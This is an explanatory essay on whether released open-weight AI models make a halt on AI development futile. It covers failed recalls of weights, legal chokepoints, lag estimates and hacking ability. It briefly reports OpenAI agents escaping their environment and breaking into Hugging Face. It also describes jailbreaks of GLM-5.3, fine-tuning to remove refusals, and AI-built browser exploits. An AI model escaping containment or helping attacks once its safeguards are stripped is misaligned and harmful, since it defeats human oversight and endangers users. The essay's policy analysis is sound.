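# Released open-weight AI models and what a halt on AI development would still have to stop

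## Model weights, open release and the argument that a halt comes too late

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the company that made it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and people and firms worldwide hold copies.

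A halt on AI development would be an enforced stop to building more capable general AI. The idea drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies have also begun to call for a slowdown. One objection is that, even if further development is dangerous, a halt would come too late because capable models are already in circulation and nobody can take them back. The strength of that objection depends on what a halt is for, and on how much people can still get out of the released models or add to them.

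### Training a model and running it

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as numbers that determine how much each part of the input affects what a model does. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights as multipliers. It then produces a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

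In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The Qwen model that a Singaporean team adapted for Southeast Asian languages in late 2025 had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily. A freshly pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it mostly continues text and follows instructions unreliably.

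Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Because post-training starts from existing weights, a developer can repeat it without paying for another pretraining run. The start-up Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and had a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ready in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the successor is a post-trained version of K3 and improved most on jobs that call for repeated coding, tool use and debugging. More broadly, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that gains in general-purpose AI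 increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger initial runs still help.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, without changing its weights. More computing power at this stage can still improve the model's performance by letting it write out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large improvements from this on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

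### From a company's computers to everyone else's

Most people use AI models that run on a company's servers, sending requests over the internet and getting back only the answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only this way for its first twelve days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot put it on sale on 23 October at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them on that date. Until then, it could refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off. It can still do this on its own servers, but it has no such control over copies on other people's servers.

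In June 2026, three days after the American company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government used its export-control powers to forbid foreign nationals from accessing the model. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it temporarily shut the model off for everyone. It was able to do so because it served the model without having published its weights. Such an order would do very little about a model whose weights are on thousands of disks.

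Releasing a model's weights also means that its developer's computing capacity no longer limits its use. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other organisations host the model on their own machines. They can also modify it, including by training away its refusals to help with harmful requests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points to thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Licences may forbid some uses, but Özcan and colleagues think they are hard to enforce, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited.

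Copying a model's weights is much easier than running the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights. At half a byte each, a common level of compression, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a single external drive. To run the model at a useful speed, the hardware must hold most of that in fast memory. Smaller models need less. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers.

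Someone who downloads a model's weights has the product of a very expensive pretraining run and can build on it, but cannot repeat the run. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, which in the usual sense also requires the code and an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

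The most frequently mentioned open-weight families are Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu AI's GLM and OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Chinese companies publish the strongest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best model that any company was then serving. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. This was Ergo, which Amazon (2026) had released two days earlier. The American position was much weaker until recently. Lambert (2026) wrote in October, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

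### Three things a halt could be for

A "halt" can refer to aims that require very different government action. The most sweeping aim is to remove existing systems, which would mean finding and deleting every copy of the released weights, or at least preventing their use. Hardly any organised campaign asks for this. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the proposed pause did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market. The campaign group PauseAI says it does not want to ban all AI and objects to the development of the largest general-purpose systems.

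Another aim is to stop any further gain in capability while leaving today's AI in use. The most developed plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The plan is meant to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications". The agreement would have to reach well beyond today's leading companies, because a gain in capability anywhere would undermine its aim.

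A halt could also apply only to the most advanced developers. This version would be the easiest to bring about, because a few companies can do part of it themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, after its agents escaped their intended environment in August 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Early pause proposals had a similar focus. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander described a debate whose participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and would leave smaller ones alone or regulate them more lightly.

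In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, feared that a campaign for a pause might end in a "partial pause" that temporarily banned large training runs but not post-training or better algorithms. Under such a halt, developers a few months behind the leaders could keep improving and publishing their models.

### The argument and the reply

Set out in order, the case that a halt comes too late has three premises.

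1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.
2. A halt succeeds only if no dangerous capability stays outside its reach.
3. Released models are dangerous already, or people can make them so by means that a halt cannot reach.

Therefore the released models have foreclosed a halt.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. If released models are or can become dangerous, and nobody can recall them, then some dangerous capability will always be beyond the reach of a halt, which is failure under premise 2.

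People tend to state only parts of the argument that a halt comes too late and imply the rest. The forum post *The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure* comes close to stating all of it. It argues that a sufficiently capable open-weight model becomes "permanent infrastructure" on release, and that the world may already be "past the threshold of containment". In January 2025 the US government drew up export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights. Another post, *The open-weight paradox*, concludes that governments cannot effectively restrict the spread of advanced capabilities once the weights are public.

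Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard and the University of Toronto, is the best-known proponent of this view. In *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026), his response to the order against Fable, he wrote that "we have opened the AI Pandora's box". By his estimate, open models are less than a year behind the leaders, so a ban would bring a short delay at best. He also gives a reason to believe premise 3. He argues that the "harness" (or scaffolding), the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work, matters as much as the model, and that a more sophisticated harness can give other models capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's. Improving a harness doesn't require a data centre. A company in Prague had used a more sophisticated harness with a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few of Anthropic's cybersecurity results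 that outsiders could verify.

Schneier's evidence is strongest against restrictions on a single company. Such restrictions were the issue in June, and the experts quoted in the WIRED article *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (Newman, 2026) were also discussing them. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer at the consultancy TPO Group, called it myopic to think that no competitor would match Anthropic or had already done so. This is a good reason to doubt that stopping the leaders would be enough, but a much weaker reason to doubt a halt that also bound their competitors. Schneier's objection to that broader halt is political. He thinks the problem needs coordinated action by the whole species, and he sees no institution able to organise it. He may well be right, but that obstacle would exist even if no company had ever published a model.

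Premise 2 holds only for a halt that aims to remove existing systems. A halt on further gains, or on the leading developers, can succeed while every released model stays in use. Premise 3 is a factual question about what released models can do and how far people can improve them with computing that a halt would not restrict.

One can accept premise 1 and still reject the conclusion. Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, is as pessimistic about open models as any of the writers above. He argues that even if the leading companies did perfect safety work, an open model would catch up within a few months to a couple of years. He sees the spread of open models as a reason to halt sooner, and concludes that the world should stop producing AI chips for training clusters, because new models, including open ones, need new computing power.

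The word "dangerous" can also change meaning between premises 2 and 3. Released models may already help criminals break into computers, and if that counts as dangerous, premise 3 is easy to accept. But Scher and colleagues propose their agreement mainly to prevent superintelligence, so a halt that did this would achieve its main purpose even if hacking got worse. Alexander distinguishes the two dangers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He expects criminals to misuse open models and governments to clamp down after the first serious incident, but he thinks an AI takeover might happen without any such warning.

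The reply does not rule out a narrower version of the argument. If people can make released models far more capable, out of sight and with modest hardware, then a halt on further gains fails at its own aim, even if it was never meant to remove existing models. There is disagreement about whether they can. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that once a model's weights were widely available, it would be hard to rule out its becoming more dangerous through later post-training. Alexander thinks that those who hold open weights today can use a model "but not improve upon it", although he grants that anyone could retrain one to hack. The two positions are closer than they look, since removing a model's refusals takes far less work than making it better at everything. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that post-training can improve a released model substantially within about three months, but the model's own developer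 did that work, with a large company's staff and computing.

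## What can and cannot be undone after weights are published

People who call a release of weights irrevocable may mean any of five things:

- nobody can delete every copy;
- the developer cannot, in practice, withdraw permission to use the model;
- nobody can repair a fault in every copy;
- nobody can monitor or cut off the use of every copy;
- nobody can make the model harder to obtain.

The claims about deletion, permission, repair and monitoring are mostly true, but the claim about access is not. This matters because governments and companies often control things by making them inconvenient or risky to get, rather than impossible.

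### Copies and licences

The best-known attempt to get weights back concerned a model that Meta had never meant to publish. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. The weights leaked on 3 March. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. The package held four versions of the model, with 7 to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 236 gigabytes together, which fits on a laptop's drive. The link used BitTorrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta could not stop the spread by having one server shut down.

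Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Meta filed takedown requests. GitHub applied Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to a whole network of 403 linked repositories, because Meta had alleged that all or most of them infringed in the same way. Removal from a cooperative site was quick and broad, but it did not affect copies on private drives. In June the U.S. Senate (2023) subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law wrote to Meta to ask how it was changing its policies in view of the model's "unrestrained availability". Six weeks later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Björkegren notes that by 2024 Meta was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models. Because Meta changed course within five months, the episode is weak evidence of what a long and determined removal campaign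 could achieve.

Microsoft acted much faster but still could not recall its model. In April 2024 its researchers released WizardLM-2, then took it down within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The commercial host OctoAI also put the model online for its customers almost at the moment Microsoft withdrew it, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft had made the 8x22B version by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, so even a perfect recall would have removed only Microsoft's additions.

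People also copy models for reasons unrelated to evading a takedown. Volunteers compress popular models and convert them into formats that suit different hardware. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models altered to remove their refusals, found that other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average. The average was higher for one publisher, huihui-ai, whose 192 originals other accounts had turned into roughly 1,800 compressed versions, more than nine for each. The copies sit under separate accounts and in separate registries, mainly Hugging Face and Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own computer, so deleting the original leaves them all in place. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of existing copies of open-weight models in general.

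Whether a developer can withdraw permission depends first on the licence it chose. Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only, so it could tell GitHub that the copies infringed its rights. Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence whose terms grant perpetual and irrevocable permission, so the people who uploaded the model again were within their rights. OpenAI chose the same licence for gpt-oss, and DeepSeek chose the similarly permissive MIT licence for R1. Even a developer that can end a licence still has to find the users and take them to court, perhaps in another country. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that the takedown procedure Meta used applies only to copyright infringement in the United States. A regulator therefore cannot use it to remove a model for being dangerous. It is also unclear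 whether copyright protects weights at all, since a computer calculates them.

### Repairs, monitoring and the off switch

A developer that keeps its weights can do what Meta and Microsoft could not. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that both were off by late that evening, while the company's other models kept running. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions*, a review of American policy on frontier models by Conner (2026). The government had removed both models from use worldwide for nineteen days by writing to one company.

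The order may have helped advertise open-weight models. The day after the shutdown, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. An article in Lawfare, an American online journal of law and national security, calls this the market's reply to the order and says the company promoted the model's "borderless access". Zhipu must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the timing suggests clever marketing more than a response to the order. But a customer who had just lost Fable could now download a model that no government could switch off in the same way.

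A company can fix a fault in a hosted model, such as a phrase that reliably gets past its safeguards, by changing the model or its filters once, and every user gets the change. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it, as Bengio and colleagues observe. They add that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, puts the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family at more than 200,000. If Alibaba fixed a fault in Qwen, those derivatives would not change until someone redid the work of adapting each one.

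Monitoring depends on where the model runs. Anthropic required its customers to let it keep their Fable data for thirty days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards and shut down successful ones. When a model runs on a private machine, the questions and answers can stay there. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists the ability to rescind access and monitor use among the things a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights.

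These statements are about copies, but the number of copies is a poor guide to how much a model is used. Many people reach open-weight models through a company that runs them, and that company can change, monitor or withdraw what it serves. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider had stopped serving ten of the fifteen models originally named for its experiments, in two waves in June and July 2026. One was a version of Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model. Anyone who has the file can still run it, but users who depended on that provider lost access.

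There is no single switch that turns off an open-weight model at every company hosting it. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that the cloud companies Together AI and Groq both served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran the weights. OpenAI could ask both to stop, but under the Apache licence neither would have to agree. A closed model can also remain available from a second provider after its developer retires it. Amazon's cloud service kept listing Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired the model from its own service. But Anthropic had chosen Amazon as a provider and could set the terms in a contract.

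### Making a model harder to get

The claim that nobody can reduce access is the weakest of the five. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main hosting sites is a "significant barrier" for many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. Hosting sites sometimes remove models without being ordered to. In June 2023 Hugging Face took down the image generator ERNIE-ViLG because of biases and harmful associations in its training data, according to *On the modification and revocation of open source licences*.

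Indirect evidence suggests that convenience strongly affects how much people use a released model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that the number of new applications built on uncensored models followed the number of compressed, ready-to-run versions more closely than the number of models uploaded. A model that nobody has compressed and copied to other sites is available in principle, but few application developers can use it. The finding concerns programmers building applications, who may give up more easily than a criminal with a particular aim. It is also awkward for regulators, because the volunteers who make a model convenient also make it hard to remove.

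Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, goes further and thinks that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model could work. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that "bad actors" would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law reaches all these companies. The usual objection is that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy replies that people make the same objection to gun control and to laws against child abuse images, and that governments rightly pass such laws anyway.

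The LLaMA leak weakens the argument about hosting sites, because the model spread through BitTorrent, which needed none of them. The argument about rented servers is stronger for the largest models, which need more hardware than most people own, and much weaker for small ones. MacCarthy sees the main gap in companies and data centres abroad, beyond the reach of American law, and proposes to close it through cooperation with China. His comparison with guns and illegal images is partly fair, because those laws reduce harm without eliminating what they prohibit, and a ban on a model could do the same. But if a single surviving copy could cause a catastrophe, reducing the number of users would provide little protection.

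### Where the law can still act

Export controls, the tool used against Anthropic, are poorly suited to weights that anyone can already download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can still work only at the right "chokepoints", places where a manageable number of companies stand between the model and the people who want to use it. The details of American export law support his argument.

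The January 2025 rule that exempted published weights required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to any country. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, so the later order against Anthropic could not have relied on it. Instead, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the company a letter requiring a licence for the two named models.

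Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this was lawful. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. A Fable user receives answers, not the weights. Handing over the weights would probably count as an export. But the regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, and published weights seem to fit that exemption much more clearly than a model kept on a company's servers. Export law is therefore strongest when a developer is about to send weights to a particular foreign recipient, and can do little to restrict them after general publication.

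After weights are published, governments can still restrict the businesses around the model, most directly hosting sites and cloud providers. In September 2026 Lawfare described reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration was also considering whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face licence requirements in trade with the United States. These proposals responded to allegations that Chinese companies had engaged in large-scale distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had not listed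 any company for distillation by mid-October and was turning to narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

The government's reading of export law in the Anthropic case could also give it control over cloud services. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if BIS may regulate remote access to a model, any company that offers AI products over the internet could face the same treatment. That would presumably include companies that serve open-weight models to foreign customers. A customer challenged the government's reading in court on 23 June, and the challenge is unresolved.

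Businesses that use AI are easier to influence than individuals. A bank or hospital has auditors, insurers and a legal department, so it is unlikely to run a prohibited model even if an employee could download it in an afternoon. MacCarthy's expectation that a ban would drive a model underground is most plausible for businesses. A model that only criminals use would attract less of the ordinary engineering work that improves software.

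Chips are the remaining chokepoint, and the government has acted on them most recently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop these companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting capacity in third countries. Such rules cannot remove a model from anyone's disk, but they can make it harder to serve a large model to millions of people or to train it much further. A halt on further gains would mostly concern that training.

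In the United States, measures aimed at the weights themselves also face an objection under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires getting the government's permission before publishing. The leading precedent concerns encryption. As Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics, share an encryption algorithm he had written. He sued, and a federal district court held that both his academic paper and source code were speech.

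The court relied on the fact that people write and read source code. Nobody can read a model's weights in that sense, which is a good reason to hesitate before extending the precedent to them. An opposing argument, also published in Lawfare, is that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to count as "pure speech". If courts accepted it, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn, which is the most demanding constitutional test. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

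The First Amendment objection would be strongest against a law that forbade publication or ordered a site to delete a model. It has little force against a limit on chips, and none if Hugging Face itself chooses to remove a file, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. It also does not apply in China, where the developers of the strongest open-weight models are based.

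### Whether an unused model fades

Hardly anybody now chooses the LLaMA of 2023, although copies still exist, because much better models are available for free. Under a halt, today's open-weight models can't be expected to fall out of use on their own in the same way, because developers would no longer be making better ones. The best open-weight model on the day a halt began might still be the best one ten years later.

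Released models would still age in some ways during a halt. A model's knowledge of events stops at the end of its training, but a user can connect it to a search engine. Operating systems and chips change, and old software eventually fails to run on them. The programs that run open-weight models are mostly public, however, so people can convert a model to a new format or keep an old machine working. A model used for breaking into computers would become less useful as defenders fixed the weaknesses it could find. Hardware also fails in time. If a halt also stopped the production of advanced chips, as Harpaz proposes, the capacity to run the largest models would shrink over the years, while small models would still run on ordinary computers.

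In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Many people believe this is impossible because the physics is widely published, but MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down.

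In interviews, designers at the American weapons laboratories said they relied on computer simulations that simplified the physics, and needed judgement to know when a simulation could mislead them. They had learned that judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and checking their predictions against nuclear tests. If testing and design stopped for long enough, the designers who had it would retire and die without successors. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to rediscover part of the craft, and in that limited sense the weapons would have been uninvented.

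The early bomb programmes give this some support. Soviet physicists had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb through espionage by 1945, but did not test their own version until 1949. Much of that time went into producing the plutonium, so missing skill cannot explain the whole delay.

The argument applies poorly to a file of weights, because the file is the finished product and a copy works exactly as well as the original. The person who runs it does not need to know how its developer chose the training data or fixed a failing training run. They mostly need to know how to install software, which thousands of public guides explain and tools like Ollama have reduced to a few commands. The file is more like a stockpiled warhead than a weapon design, but even a warhead needs specialists to maintain it and replace parts that decay, whereas the file only needs to be copied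 to a new disk from time to time.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies much better to making new frontier models. Mozilla's survey found that developers publish weights far more readily than their data recipes, and much of what their staff know about large training runs is probably not written down. If a halt lasted long enough for those teams to disperse, anyone starting again would have to rediscover some of that knowledge, though it is hard to say how much. Published research would shorten the work, as would the released models, which can already write much of the code.

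## What the released models can do as they stand

If the released models are dangerous enough without further training, premise 3 is true regardless of how much people could improve them. Researchers usually describe open-weight models by their lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same level. Most recent estimates fall between three and eight months. Lag only compares open models with closed ones, so it cannot show by itself whether either kind is dangerous.

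### Estimates of the lag

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with that of closed models released earlier. One part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels from technically minded beginner to expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

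The other part used simulated company networks in which a model had to plan and carry out a long attack alone. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. It trusts the network result less because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The result is also harder to interpret, since a model that stalls halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

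Other estimates cover more than hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. It also has a separate index for hacking, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, pooled tests of hacking, software, science and mathematics in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result. Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale.

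| Estimate | Date | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
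| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident. CAISI's scores fit this pattern. On a public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 90%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 80%. Both models scored 95% or more on each test of school competition mathematics, so these tests are now too easy to separate them. For a related reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns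 against measuring models of all ages with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI found that their lag in hacking was narrowing, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that their general lag had widened slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was about three months.

None of these estimates directly measures the ability to do AI research, which matters most if the fear is that AI will speed up its own development. The nearest substitute comes from METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and some come from machine-learning research. Mozilla calculated from METR's data that open models trail by about 4.4 months.

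### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

The difference in ability that a lag represents depends on how fast closed models are improving. If the length of task they can handle doubles every *D* months, and open models are *L* months behind, then closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla's figures are 4.4 months for *L* and 5.5 for *D*, which gives a ratio of 1.74, so when the best closed model can handle a twelve-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours. If closed models doubled every two months instead, the same lag would give a ratio of about 4.6.

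Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in mid-June, only 3.4 months after a closed model reached that score. But by then the best closed model scored 60.

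Hacking ability jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, giving it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and asking it to build working attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The best closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. By Raschka's measure, though, it was only 95 days behind when its weights came out.

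A lag can also grow while the models stay the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. After another 29 days, it was 93 days behind. If a halt stopped all new models, the lag would keep growing by a day every day, although the gap in ability would not change.

All these figures understate how far the released models trail the leading companies' best models, because the lag is usually measured from a model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches an Anthropic model released about three months before it, but if Anthropic had finished that model two months before releasing it, the real lag would be about five months. Companies also withhold models on purpose. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities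 in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The most dangerous existing weights may therefore be ones that only a few companies hold, and a halt can still keep those out of circulation.

### Hacking

The strongest evidence that open models are already dangerous comes from a controlled test of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the fix reaches users, and the model worked backwards from that code to the flaw. The attacks could have stolen files and passwords from a person who opened the wrong web page, even if they clicked on nothing.

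Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but government testers at CAISI found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an attack when the request was worded as an ordinary technical task. Zhipu seems to have taken the danger seriously. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

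Longer attacks are still hard for GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though the leading closed models did better. Simulated attacks are also easier than real ones. The simulation "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers deliberately included. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone first gives it a way in.

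The clearest statement from outside the laboratory comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said the attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC did not distinguish attacks that used open models from those that used resellers, so its statement does not show how many depended on open weights. Some attackers would presumably turn to the resellers if open models disappeared.

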